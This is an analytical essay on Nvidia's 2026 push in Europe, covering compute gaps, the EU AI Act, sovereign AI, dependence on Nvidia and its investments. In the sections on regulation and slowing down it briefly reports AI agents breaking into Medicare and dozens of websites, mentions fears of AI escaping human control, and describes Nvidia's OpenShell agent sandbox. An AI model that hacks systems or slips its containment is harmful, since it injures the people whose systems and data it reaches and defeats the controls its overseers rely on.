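High electricity prices are another popular explanation for Europe's lack of capacity. According to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for power as American ones. This matters less for AI than for, say, aluminium. A modern GPU with its share of the cooling draws about 2 kilowatts, so its electricity costs 16 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and 40 cents an hour at 20 cents. The extra 24 cents is 8% of a rental price of $3 an hour, which is a handicap but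 hardly enough to explain a fifteenfold gap in capacity. Waiting for a grid connection can be a bigger obstacle. If a site has to wait three years for power, Nvidia's container saves little time, since workers could have assembled an ordinary data centre during the wait. Huang presents AI's demand for power as a benefit because he says it will help pay for new ways of generating electricity.

Europe's divided market makes it harder for its startups to grow into large customers for compute. Health software is an extreme case because each country has its own insurers, medical records and rules. Doctolib bought a British company to enter the British market. A shortage of talent looks like a weaker explanation. Huang said in London that Germany had plenty of talent and that perhaps Europeans were in the habit of overcomplicating things, according to CNBC remarks quoted by Global Times' *黄仁勋直接对德国总理说*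 (2026). But talented people can leave, as Hugging Face's French founders did.

A shortage of compute constrains European AI development, and more compute would help some developers. But the shortage looks more like a result of scarce capital and scattered customers than an independent cause.

### The advantage in physical AI

Huang was more flattering about Europe's factories, saying in Berlin that no region had "dedicated itself to making mechatronics, electronics and mechanical systems" with such precision and craft. (Mechatronics combines mechanical parts with electronics and control software.) He argued that the resulting skills and data were an excellent basis for physical AI, trend.at reported.

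A robot needs accurate motors, gears and sensors, and someone who understands the factory where it will work. Manufacturers can also use their knowledge of a factory to build a digital twin, a simulation of the real site. An engineer who wants to move a robot by 30 centimetres can first check in the twin whether it will hit anything, without stopping production. In his conversation with Merz on 19 October, translated in Guancha's *“世界科先声”编译* (2026), Huang predicted that every company would have two factories, a real one and a digital one. ABC News' *Nvidia CEO urges German manufacturers to adopt AI* (2026) reports that he also reassured manufacturers that digital technology won't replace heavy industry.

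Merz called the data inside German companies a secret weapon, and Huang called it a natural resource. The data is useful for training some AI models but not others. A manufacturer's records of temperature and vibration can train a model to predict when a machine will break down, but training a robot to pick up a bolt requires movement data that few factories have recorded. The data also belongs to thousands of companies. Merz used the occasion to ask the Mittelstand, Germany's small and medium-sized businesses, to let AI use their data, which suggests that many of them don't yet.

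China is a bigger problem for Huang's claim. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, and Chinese factories installed 54% of them. In 2023 Germany had 429 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, ahead of the United States with 295 but behind China with 470. These figures show that China has at least as many places to try out physical AI as Europe, and is adding them much faster. They don't measure precision or craft, so Huang may be right about quality.

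European production of humanoid robots is only beginning. Agile Robots told Reuters that it planned to make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoids in 2027 with Nvidia's help. The most visible European robots in Berlin were the 25-centimetre-tall Microducks, which the French startup Pollen Robotics developed with Hugging Face.

### Which race?

"Race" can mean building the most capable models, using AI throughout industry, or having the most data centres. A country can do well in one of these and badly in another. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 42% of companies in Denmark with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, more than twice the EU average of 20%. But Denmark has no developer to rival OpenAI. Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, but American companies own many of the largest, and Ireland isn't a leading producer of AI models. The Netherlands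 has few large AI developers, but the world's most advanced chip factories need machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

Merz wants Germany to be among the most advanced countries at applying AI, especially in manufacturing. It could get there with American or Chinese models. Huang went further in Berlin, saying that Europe should produce AI as well as consume it. He may have had robots and specialised industrial models in mind, which are a much more realistic goal than overtaking OpenAI. The largest machine that Pilz and colleagues found, xAI's Colossus, already had 200,000 AI chips in March 2025, 50 times as many as Mistral used for Large 4.

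How urgently Europe should build also depends on which race it is in. If the price of computing falls by 20% a year, a buyer who waits a year gets 25% more of it for the same money. That is a good reason for a government to delay buying hardware for a data centre that has no tenants yet. A manufacturer has less to gain from waiting, because its staff learn which uses of AI work by trying them, and it can rent the few GPUs they need. Huang's advice to act "now" therefore suits manufacturers better than governments, although a government's purchase would be worth far more to Nvidia.

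### Jobs

Huang's message for Europe at the Berlin press conference was that AI creates jobs. He had argued this more fully in July, calling the fear of mass unemployment absurd and saying that people were confusing tasks with professions. Critics wonder whether his position at Nvidia explains his optimism, according to TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang calls fear of mass job losses* (2026).

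A profession consists of many tasks, and a machine that takes over some of them leaves the worker more time for the others. Whether employment falls depends on how much more work customers then want:

workers needed = total output ÷ output per worker

The distinction between tasks and professions is correct, but it doesn't settle whether engineers will keep their jobs. If 100 engineers design 100 parts a month and AI doubles what each can do, the company needs only 75 of them to fill orders for 150 parts. It keeps all 100 only if orders double. Cheaper design may well double orders in a growing field, but this is less likely where customers already have what they need.

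Huang also thinks the warnings do harm. He argued in the spring that they can lead to shortages of critical workers, according to *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026). This is plausible, since a student who expects AI to replace a profession has little reason to spend years training for it. But an employer or student who trusts an overconfident promise of new jobs can make an equally serious mistake.

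Jobs are another reason for Europe to care more about adopting AI than about its share of GPUs. A data centre employs many builders and electricians for a year or two but relatively few people afterwards, and the factories that make its chips are mostly in Asia. Most of the lasting jobs from AI in Europe would therefore have to come from companies that use it or build products with it.

### Regulation before an industry exists

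On 19 October Merz asked Huang how Europe should regulate AI. Merz said the EU was discussing tougher rules and should neither leave the technology alone nor restrict it too much. According to Global Times, which drew on a Business Insider report, Huang answered that companies first develop technology that makes AI safe, then adopt good practices for using it, and industry and governments add regulation only after that. "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," Basu quotes him as saying. Merz replied that the rules should be European at least, and preferably global. Huang cut in and asked him to give Germany a chance.

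Taken literally, the premise is false, because a country can be harmed by AI it had no part in building. Dagens PS mentions an AI agent that hacked Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and AFP refers to break-ins at dozens of websites by models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Europeans use these companies' models every day, so European governments would have plenty to regulate even if no European company ever trained one.

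A better version of Huang's point is that regulation falls hardest on newcomers. If complying with a law costs €400,000, a startup with a budget of €2 million spends a fifth of it on compliance. A company with Nvidia's revenue takes in that much in about half a minute. Strict rules can therefore protect large American developers from European competitors, even if legislators intended the opposite.

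How much this applies to the EU's AI Act depends on which part of the Act covers a company. Most of the Act regulates uses of AI. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions. Developers must document these models, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks.

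The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements apply in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine those models' developers until August 2026. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI inside products such as machinery and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 and the second to August 2028. Much of the physical AI that Huang hopes Europe will build has the later deadline under either timetable.

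The timing also makes the Act a poor explanation for Europe's position. The American lead was already enormous in March 2025, when Pilz and colleagues took their measurements. By then the Act's bans had been in effect for a month, and most of its other obligations had not yet taken effect. Some investors may have stayed away in anticipation of the law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, and older rules on personal data may have discouraged others.

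Huang proposes regulating products that use AI and leaving the underlying technology alone. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made this proposal to Merz and, before that, at a meeting on AI hosted by King Charles, where he argued against treating AI like social media. His proposal is closer to the AI Act than his tone suggests, because most of the Act already takes this approach. He would presumably drop the part on general-purpose models.

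That part is hard to replace with product rules. If a model is good at breaking into computers, every product that runs on it may inherit the ability, and fixing the model once is easier than checking a thousand products. An agent that can browse, program and send messages also has no single application for a regulator to inspect. Huang's approach works much better for self-driving cars and surgical robots, because Europe already has safety authorities and established tests for those.

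### Calls to slow down

Some people reject the idea of a race altogether. Dina wrote on 13 October that calls to slow AI development were growing in Europe as Huang arrived, but did not name anyone who had made them. Supporters of a slowdown generally argue that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control them. For example, if researchers need a year to understand each generation of models and a new one appears every six months, they will be three generations behind after three years. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, so supporters of a slowdown usually want rules or an agreement that bind everyone.

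In late September Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, warned that AI in the wrong hands could now create viruses that kill hundreds of millions of people, or cyberattacks that shut down the power grid. Some critics expect AI to escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. Huang calls them "doomers". In July he told Axios that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense", and in Berlin he called the idea an invention that thrives because it makes headlines. That may explain why newspapers print the prediction, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is wrong.

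Huang calls himself a "responsible optimist". In Stockholm he said that nobody can hope, dream, regulate or campaign their way to safe AI, and that somebody has to build the technology that makes it safe. But he also said that developers shouldn't release unsafe models, and in Berlin he added that anyone who knows they are causing damage must stop at once. The difficulty is that people who want a slowdown mostly worry about dangers that a developer doesn't know about until after release, or until it is too late to reverse them.

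Nvidia's own contribution is OpenShell, open-source software that confines an agent to a sandbox. The agent can't open a file or contact a website directly. Each request goes through OpenShell, which checks it against the company's rules and allows or blocks it. This is sensible engineering, and it works whatever the agent is trying to do, provided the sandbox has no holes. But someone has to write the rules, and a permitted action can still do harm. For example, an agent with permission to send email can send a customer's secrets to the wrong person. OpenShell also does nothing about the people Gates has in mind, because they would not install it.

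Huang's remark in Stockholm that the techniques for containing agents are already well known is hard to reconcile with the break-ins. If the techniques work, four of the world's leading AI companies failed to use them properly, which is an argument for making them compulsory. If the companies did use them, the techniques aren't good enough yet, and more time would help. So far the industry has preferred voluntary measures. AFP reports that the heads of the big AI companies adopted a non-binding code of conduct, to the satisfaction of President Donald Trump, who opposes compulsory rules.

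Europe faces a less stark choice between racing and slowing down than either side suggests. It has something like 5% of the world's AI computing, so if it stopped training large models, it would barely delay the most capable ones. It has more influence through its market rules and international agreements. A model that checks car doors for scratches has very little to do with engineered viruses, so a government could push AI into its factories while supporting an international limit on the most powerful models. Merz is close to this position. He told Huang that he wanted AI throughout German manufacturing and rules for it, preferably global ones.

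## Sovereign AI and dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia's main argument to European governments in October was that its products would give them sovereign AI. Whether they would depends on what a country wants to control. A French hospital might keep its records in France, on machines that a French company owns, and still analyse them with an American model that it can't alter. Sovereign AI involves at least five kinds of control:

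- Data: where an organisation stores its data, and whether the data leaves the country when a model processes it.
- Data centre: who owns the building and machines, and can therefore decide who uses them or switch them off.
- Model: who can adapt the model, and whether users can keep a version after its developer withdraws it.
- Chips: who designs and makes the hardware, and who decides which customers get it first.
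- Law: whose courts can demand the data, and whose export rules apply to the chips.

Storing data in Europe doesn't guarantee legal control over it. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order an American company to hand over data it holds abroad. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft France told the French Senate he could not guarantee that French citizens' data, which Microsoft stores in Europe, would never go to the US government without French approval.

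A European organisation that buys Nvidia's machines and runs an open-weight model on them can control its data, data centre and model, but not the supply of chips. American export rules still apply to any further chips it orders.

### Huang's case for open-weight models

In Paris, Dina reports, Huang argued that open models suit Europe because customers can adapt them to their own languages and needs, and because they cost less to run. He is largely right about adaptation. A common method leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction. If W is one of the grids of numbers in the model, then

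adapted W = W + B × A

where B is a tall, narrow grid and A a short, wide one. A W of 8,000 by 8,000 contains 64 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain 256,000 numbers between them, or 0.4% as many. A hospital could train such a correction on a few thousand Finnish discharge letters, with far less compute than the original training took. Some developers of closed models also sell adaptation, but the hospital would have to send them the letters, and it would lose the adapted model if the developer retired the original.

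Language also affects the price. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and online services usually charge by the token. A model trained mostly on English may need twice as many tokens for a Finnish document as for its English translation, which would double the cost. Someone with the model's parameters can add Finnish tokens and retrain the model to use them.

Running an open-weight model is cheaper only for organisations that use it a lot. Suppose a company rents eight GPUs at $3 an hour each, and together they can produce 10 million tokens an hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $2.40. If a closed service charges $10 per million tokens, the company saves money if it keeps its GPUs busy more than 24% of the time. A small firm that asks a few hundred questions a day would do better to pay by the token, though it could choose a European service that runs an open-weight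 model for many customers.

Six days before Huang spoke, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba told an audience in Turin that open source was the only way for Europe to be truly independent. Dina points out that neither man is European and that both sell what a European developer would need. Alibaba sells cloud computing and publishes its own models. The chairman's claim is also too strong, since a European company could be just as independent with a closed model it built itself.

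Dina's main objection is that open weights make the model cheaper but don't reduce the hardware bill, which customers still pay to Nvidia. Open weights may even increase that bill. Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 GPUs, which would cost roughly $17 million at $3 an hour, before salaries, data and failed experiments. Everyone who downloads the model avoids that expense. But if 500 organisations each run it on eight GPUs, they need another 4,000 GPUs between them. Nvidia therefore has a good commercial reason to give models away and encourage others to do the same. Huang's advice can still be right for customers, who can save money on the model even if Nvidia sells more chips as a result.

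### Three European cases

The table compares a closed American model with three European projects.

| Kind of control | Closed American model, used online | Mistral Large 4 on a company's own machines | Sferical One | Public supercomputers announced in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Leaves the organisation and perhaps Europe | Stays with the company | Stays in Sweden | Stays at the computing centre |
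| Data centre | Usually an American cloud company | The company | The Swedish consortium | Mostly public bodies and universities |
| Model | The developer | The company, within Mistral's licence | The users, if they choose open-weight models | The users, if they choose open-weight models |
| Chips | Mostly American | Nvidia, in most cases | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Law | American law covers the provider | European law for data, American export rules for chips | European law for data, American export rules for chips | European law for data, American export rules for chips |

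Mistral Large 4 is the best test of Huang's argument because a European company controls so much of it. According to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026), Mistral trained the model in its own European data centres on text in more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. Franzen puts the hardware at 4,000 GPUs, while Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) gives 3,800 Nvidia chips, so the larger number may be rounded.

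Mistral promises users the power to "own, customize, and control their AI". It published the weights in late October, so anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without sending questions to Mistral. The model has a trillion parameters. It uses only 49 billion of them for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need a different selection. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up a terabyte. A recent Nvidia GPU holds a little under 200 gigabytes, so a user needs at least six and in practice probably eight. Renting eight all year at $3 an hour each costs about $210,000, which a ministry or bank can easily afford but a village doctor can't.

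The licence also affects users' control. Large 4's predecessor came with Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the model commercially. Franzen reported before the release that Mistral planned to write its own licence for Large 4, and on 9 October Le Recul found that the company's documentation still listed the terms as "Coming soon". A custom licence can, for example, require large companies to pay. Such a condition would limit users' control only modestly, and a European court could settle any dispute over it.

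Choosing an open-weight model can also mean accepting a weaker one. In blind comparisons of programming answers reported by Mistral, graders preferred Large 4 to two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 64% of prompts, but preferred Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78%. The difference may not matter for summarising hospital letters, but it could matter a lot for finding flaws in banking software.

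*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Mistral distributes the weights through Hugging Face. Nvidia agreed in September to buy that platform, and Euronews' *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?* (2026) raised the question of what this would mean for Europe. The purchase would probably change very little for a model that is already public. Downloading a terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and users who have a copy no longer need the website. The purchase could matter more for small developers, who rely on the platform to find users.

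If Nvidia stopped supplying Mistral tomorrow, Mistral would keep Large 4 and the GPUs it owns. It could train a model of the same size in another two months. A model that needed ten times as much computing would take 20 months on the same machines, and by then competitors with newer chips would have released newer models.

Sferical One, the supercomputer that Swedish companies bought and run for their own use, largely gives its owners the kinds of control they care about most. The data stays in Sweden, so a bank or defence company can keep its secrets from a cloud provider. But when the consortium replaces the machine in five years, it will probably have to buy from Nvidia or another American chip designer.

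Public computing centres have made the same choice on a larger scale. In June 2026, at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, NVIDIA (2026) announced that 35 supercomputers using its technology were in development across 23 European countries to serve more than three million researchers. It said its share of Europe's AI factory construction was over 90%. The largest machine it described, Italy's IT4LIA, will have more than 8,000 GPUs. Bavaria's Blue Swan will have 1,000, Stuttgart's HammerHAI over 850 and Sweden's Mimer 400.

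All five systems that Nvidia described in detail use its GPUs and networking equipment, and IT4LIA will also use Nvidia's commercial software. But Markus Blume, Bavaria's science minister, called the model that Blue Swan will train "innovative and independent", and Gabriella Scipione of the Italian computing centre CINECA said IT4LIA was strengthening "Europe's technological autonomy". Both statements are reasonable if they refer to models and data, because Bavaria will decide what its model learns and Italian researchers won't have to ask an American cloud company for computing time.

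Companies that sell computing use the word "sovereign" more loosely. Polarise (2026), a German company with data centres in Germany and Norway, launched a "sovereign AI platform" at Nvidia's Berlin conference. Its announcement lists Nvidia's computing as part of the system and states that "each layer of it is eventually owned and operated by a European entity". A European company can own an Nvidia GPU, but it can't make a replacement.

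### What Nvidia offered in Berlin

The container-sized computing centre that Huang presented in Berlin is called the Vera Rubin DSX Pod. Vera is Nvidia's CPU, and Rubin is the generation of GPUs after Blackwell. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026), each pod contains 504 GPUs in seven cabinets of 72, along with networking, cooling and electrical equipment. LeMagIT's *DSX Pod* (2026) describes it as a reference design, meaning Nvidia publishes the plans and other manufacturers can build the containers.

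In his written statement, quoted by Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia’s Berlin GTC*, Huang promised "months to weeks", a more cautious claim about the time saved than he made in his speech. According to ServerNews, the two-week installation time applies only if the customer has already prepared the site. A pod would help a government that has a grid connection and wants its own machines quickly. European firms could do much of the construction, so some of the money would stay in Europe, though most of the value is in the cabinets.

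Nvidia also offered a package of chips and open-weight models as sovereign AI. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists Nemotron for language and images, Kumo for business data, Cosmos for robots, Alpamayo for self-driving vehicles, BioNeMo for biology and Ising for quantum computers. Briski, a vice president at Nvidia, writes that organisations can customise the models with local data and run them on infrastructure they control. Nvidia publishes training data and recipes for Nemotron as well as the weights, which makes it easier for a European university to check or rebuild parts of it.

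Mistral and Black Forest Labs contribute to Nemotron through a coalition that Nvidia organises, so Europe's best-known model developers are helping to improve the models that Nvidia uses to sell chips. The two companies may gain engineering help and influence over the models in return.

Nvidia optimises these models for its own products. Alpamayo 2 Edge, for example, is designed to run best on Nvidia's computer for cars. An earlier Nvidia design for sovereign AI similarly combined Blackwell chips, Nvidia networking and Nvidia AI Enterprise, a suite of licensed software. A government that buys the whole package avoids having to make parts from different suppliers work together, but it would pay more to change supplier later because it would have to replace several parts at once.

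Six weeks after Berlin, Nvidia described its open models differently at a conference in Washington, where it announced more of them to "advance U.S. technology leadership" (NVIDIA, 2026). Both descriptions can be true, because a European company that adapts Nemotron controls its own copy but also strengthens an American supplier.

### What makes leaving Nvidia costly

The best-known obstacle is CUDA, the software programmers have used since 2007 to write programs for Nvidia's GPUs. It includes a programming language based on C++, tools for finding errors, and libraries of fast routines for common jobs such as multiplying grids of numbers. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips unless someone translates them.

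Most AI developers rarely write CUDA themselves. They use PyTorch, a free library that passes the work to CUDA on Nvidia chips or to ROCm, the equivalent from the American company AMD. An ordinary PyTorch program may run on AMD's GPUs after small changes. Code that specialists have tuned by hand to train large models faster takes more work to move, because they may have to rewrite and retest it.

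Suppose a company rents 1,000 GPUs at $3 an hour, or $26 million a year, and a rival's chips cost 20% less for the same performance. Switching would save $5.3 million a year. If 20 engineers at $150,000 each needed a year to move the software, the move would cost $3 million, which the company would recover after seven months of savings. A company with 100 GPUs would save only $530,000 a year and, if the move took as much work, would need almost six years to recover the cost, longer than it would normally keep the hardware. If the software ran at 80% of its former speed on the new chips, neither company would save anything.

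Networking is a less familiar obstacle. During training, GPUs must repeatedly exchange the adjustments they calculate, and they may sit idle while they wait. If these exchanges take up a fifth of a 60-day training run, using a network half as fast would extend the run to 72 days. Many supercomputers use a fast type of network called InfiniBand. Nvidia bought its main supplier, Mellanox, in 2020, and says its networking equipment connects 376 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. A centre can add AMD machines to its Nvidia ones, but it will usually have to run them as two separate computers, because training one model across both is difficult.

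Supply is the third obstacle. TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory used with them. Nvidia orders capacity from these suppliers far in advance. If many European customers decided to switch in the same year, AMD might not be able to deliver enough GPUs, however good its software had become.

The dependence may also spread to quantum computing. Harold, an industry analyst, points out in *European AI factories everywhere, still Nvidia* that Nvidia doesn't have to guess which type of quantum computer will win, since all of them need ordinary computers for calibration and error correction. Pasqal, Quandela and Alice & Bob, three French companies with very different machines, are all connecting them to GPU systems. Harold doubts claims that Europe is gradually separating from Nvidia, because Nvidia supplies so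 much of what Europe is building. Nvidia's own figure of over 90% supports him, but Nvidia is the seller, and the figure includes machines that don't exist yet.

### Europe's alternatives in late 2026

AMD is the most practical alternative to Nvidia, and Europe has already used its chips at scale. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that EuroHPC and a group of European countries paid for, has nearly 12,000 AMD GPUs. The University of Turku and Silo AI, a Finnish company that AMD bought in 2024, used LUMI to train Poro, an open model for Finnish and English. The French supercomputer Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC ordered in 2025, will also use AMD GPUs. A second supplier gives Europe more bargaining power and protects it if Nvidia raises prices or runs short. It doesn't help against American export rules, since AMD is American too.

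Google and Amazon design AI chips that customers mostly rent in those companies' clouds. Europeans who switched to them would become less dependent on Nvidia, but would give up ownership of the data centre. China's Huawei also sells AI chips, but in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using them could break American export rules, which would be a serious risk for any European company with business in the United States.

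Several European companies design processors, including Axelera AI in the Netherlands and VSORA in France, which make chips for running finished models. Running models is easier than training them because the chips need to exchange less data. In 2025 the EU and its partners started DARE, a €240 million project to develop European chips for supercomputers and AI. Nvidia spent nearly $13 billion on research and development in its 2025 financial year, the equivalent of DARE's whole budget about every eight days. Within a few years, European chips could plausibly take over some specialised work, such as recognising objects in a factory, but they are very unlikely to be used to train a successor to Large 4.

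Renting computing from a third country doesn't avoid dependence on Nvidia either. Kazakhstan hopes to sell computing to Europe, but it is seeking partnerships with Nvidia to do so (Liang and Chen, 2026, *Can Kazakhstan really be Europe's AI factory?*). European customers would then depend on Kazakh law as well as American chips.

### What American export rules could do

The United States can restrict sales of Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan, because US export rules cover many foreign products made with American technology. A European chip that TSMC made with American software and equipment could fall under the same rules.

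Most EU countries came close to facing US limits on AI chip imports in 2025. In January the Biden administration published a rule that would have given 18 allies, including ten EU members such as France, Germany and Sweden, almost unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The other 17 EU members, among them Poland and Portugal, would have faced caps on how many they could import. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply.

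American policy in late 2026 focused mainly on China. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) reported in December that the United States had closed routes for smuggling GPUs to China, and that GPU rental prices in Asia had then fallen. A complete ban on sales to Europe seems unlikely because it would cost Nvidia billions of dollars and push Europe to develop or buy other chips, and because the Trump administration has had an official programme since July 2025 to promote exports of American AI systems.

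Milder measures are easier to imagine. The US government could require a licence for each large order, or threaten delays during a dispute over trade or the regulation of American technology companies. Either would hurt a European developer that needed its GPUs by a certain date. Europe could threaten to retaliate by withholding the ASML machines that TSMC needs to make advanced chips. But those machines contain American parts, and withholding them would also reduce the supply of chips to Europe.

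### Hardware already bought

Basu concludes that countries seeking independence in AI may end up relying more than ever on one American company. The best reply is that relying on a company for hardware they already own is much less dangerous than relying on it for an online service, which can stop within minutes. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but Europeans who saw the report still had reason to wonder what would happen to a hospital that used an American AI model online.

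A Swedish data centre doesn't need Nvidia's ongoing permission to run its GPUs. If new deliveries stopped and 5% of the GPUs failed each year, a centre with 1,000 of them would still have about 815 after four years. It could also keep using any model it had downloaded. A hospital that moves from an online American model to its own machines may not be adding a dependence on Nvidia, because OpenAI and many other providers already run their models on Nvidia's GPUs. Those providers could also cut off the hospital's access.

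The reply is weaker for software. IT4LIA will use Nvidia AI Enterprise, which Nvidia normally sells by subscription. The 2025 list price was $4,500 per GPU per year, or $36 million for 8,000 GPUs, though a public buyer would probably pay much less. If the subscription ended, the centre would lose support and security updates. It could switch to free software for many jobs, and it would be sensible to test this in advance.

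The distinction would also disappear if someone could disable the chips remotely. To prevent smuggling, members of the US Congress introduced a bill in 2025 that would require advanced chips to verify their location. Nvidia responded that its GPUs had no "kill switches" and should not have them. European buyers can't fully verify that claim themselves, but they could write a ban on kill switches into their contracts and could keep their most sensitive machines off the internet.

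Ownership mainly gives Europe time. A centre can use its GPUs for perhaps five years, though they will fall further behind the newest ones every year. Developing a replacement can easily take longer. The French company SiPearl, founded in 2019 to design a European processor for supercomputers, finished designing its first chip only in 2025, and that chip is a CPU, not a GPU.

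## Whether the investments finance demand for Nvidia's own chips

Critics argue that Nvidia's circular financing makes demand for its GPUs look stronger than it is. The criticism is serious when applied to OpenAI and to neoclouds such as CoreWeave, but it matters much less for the startups Huang named in October, which are too small to affect Nvidia's results.

### How the money comes back

1. Nvidia pays a startup for new shares.
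2. The startup uses part of the money to rent GPUs from a cloud company, or to buy its own.
3. The cloud company uses part of the rent to pay for the GPUs it bought from Nvidia, or to order more.
4. Nvidia reports the chip sales as revenue, and investors who see its revenue growing may pay more for Nvidia's own shares.

Critics object partly because of how Nvidia accounts for the two transactions. Nvidia doesn't record the share purchase as an expense, since it has exchanged cash for another asset. The chip sale adds to revenue and profit immediately. If the startup fails, Nvidia records a loss on the shares, but this may be years after the sale.

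Suppose Nvidia buys $100 million of new shares in a startup, which spends 40% of the money on compute. Half of that spending reaches Nvidia, and the rest pays for buildings, electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit. These numbers are hypothetical. Then:

revenue returned = stake × share spent on compute × part that reaches Nvidia

This comes to $20 million. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026, so it kept 74.8 cents of each dollar of sales after paying the direct costs of its products. At that margin, its gross profit on the $20 million would be about $15 million.

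The result depends heavily on what the startup does. A robotics developer like Genesis AI needs GPUs for simulation and training, while a business-software company like Pigment probably spends most of its money on staff. The shares in the table are again hypothetical.

| Company receiving $100 million | Spent on compute | Part that reaches Nvidia | Nvidia's revenue | Nvidia's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
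| Startup in the example | 40% | 50% | $20 million | $15.0 million |
| Robotics developer | 60% | 50% | $30 million | $22.4 million |
| Business-software company | 10% | 50% | $5 million | $3.7 million |

Even if a startup spent the whole $100 million on Nvidia's products, Nvidia would earn only $74.8 million in gross profit. Buying a stake purely to create sales would therefore lose Nvidia at least a quarter of its money, unless the shares kept some value or the startup also bought GPUs with money from other sources.

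The effect on Nvidia's share price could in theory be larger. Nvidia's market value of $5.7 trillion was about 12 times its annual revenue at the October quarter's rate. If investors valued an extra $20 million of yearly revenue at the same multiple, Nvidia would be worth about $246 million more. That is well over twice what it paid for the stake, but only about 0.004% of Nvidia's value. Investors also pay that multiple because they expect sales to last, and sales to the startup would stop when its money ran out.

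The example assumes that the startup couldn't have raised the money elsewhere. If a venture capital firm would have invested the same $100 million, the startup would have rented the same GPUs, and Nvidia's stake created no extra demand. This is quite likely for promising startups, which often have several investors to choose from.

### The $99 billion in Nvidia's filings

According to *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years* (Dina, 2026), Nvidia's shareholdings were worth $2.2 billion in 2024, about $7 billion in July 2025 and $99 billion in July 2026. Nvidia's quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026) confirms the July 2026 figure. The company reported $47.7 billion in listed companies, $47.9 billion mainly in private ones and $3.3 billion in companies that finance infrastructure, a total of $98.9 billion. For July 2025 the filing gives only the private part, $3.8 billion, which is consistent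 with a total of about $7 billion but doesn't confirm it.

The $99 billion is what the shares were worth, and Nvidia paid much less for them. The changes over six months were:

- Holdings on 25 January 2026: $40.0 billion
- Shares bought: plus $42.4 billion
- Shares sold: minus $7.2 billion
- Gains: plus $23.7 billion
- Holdings on 26 July 2026: $98.9 billion

Gains thus account for two-fifths of the increase. The headline on Dina's article describes all $99 billion as shares in companies that buy Nvidia's chips. That is too broad, because one of the largest holdings is in Intel, which makes processors itself. Nvidia paid $5 billion for that stake, which was worth $30 billion at the end of June.

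In October, Dina reported that Nvidia had committed more than $40 billion to shares in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. The September article gives the same sum for the year so far. Nvidia's filing has no four-month figure, but the company had spent $42.4 billion in the six months to late July and promised another $25 billion. It could plausibly have committed $40 billion by the end of April and paid some of it later.

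The $30 billion for OpenAI is harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Dina calls it a single cheque from February, but Nvidia's purchases of shares in private companies, minus sales, came to only $17.9 billion between 26 January and 26 April. Nvidia sold $7.2 billion of shares of all kinds in the whole half-year, so even if those were all private shares sold in the first three months, it bought no more than about $25 billion. Nvidia therefore probably promised the $30 billion in February and is paying in instalments. Some of the $25 billion it still owed in July may be for OpenAI.

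The $42.4 billion that Nvidia spent on shares in six months is large enough to matter, equal to 24% of its revenue in the same period. The part that came back as chip sales must be much smaller, because some of the companies buy few GPUs and AI developers have many other costs. But even a quarter of the total would be over $10 billion.

### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

The charge fits a neocloud much better than an ordinary startup because a neocloud spends most of its money on GPUs and borrows to buy more. Suppose Nvidia invests $100 million in one, and lenders add $300 million because the investment makes them trust the company more. The neocloud spends 90% of the $400 million on data centres, and 70% of that goes to Nvidia. Nvidia would receive $252 million in revenue and $188 million in gross profit, nearly twice the price of its stake. It would still gain if the shares became worthless,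 as long as it didn't have to cover the lenders' losses.

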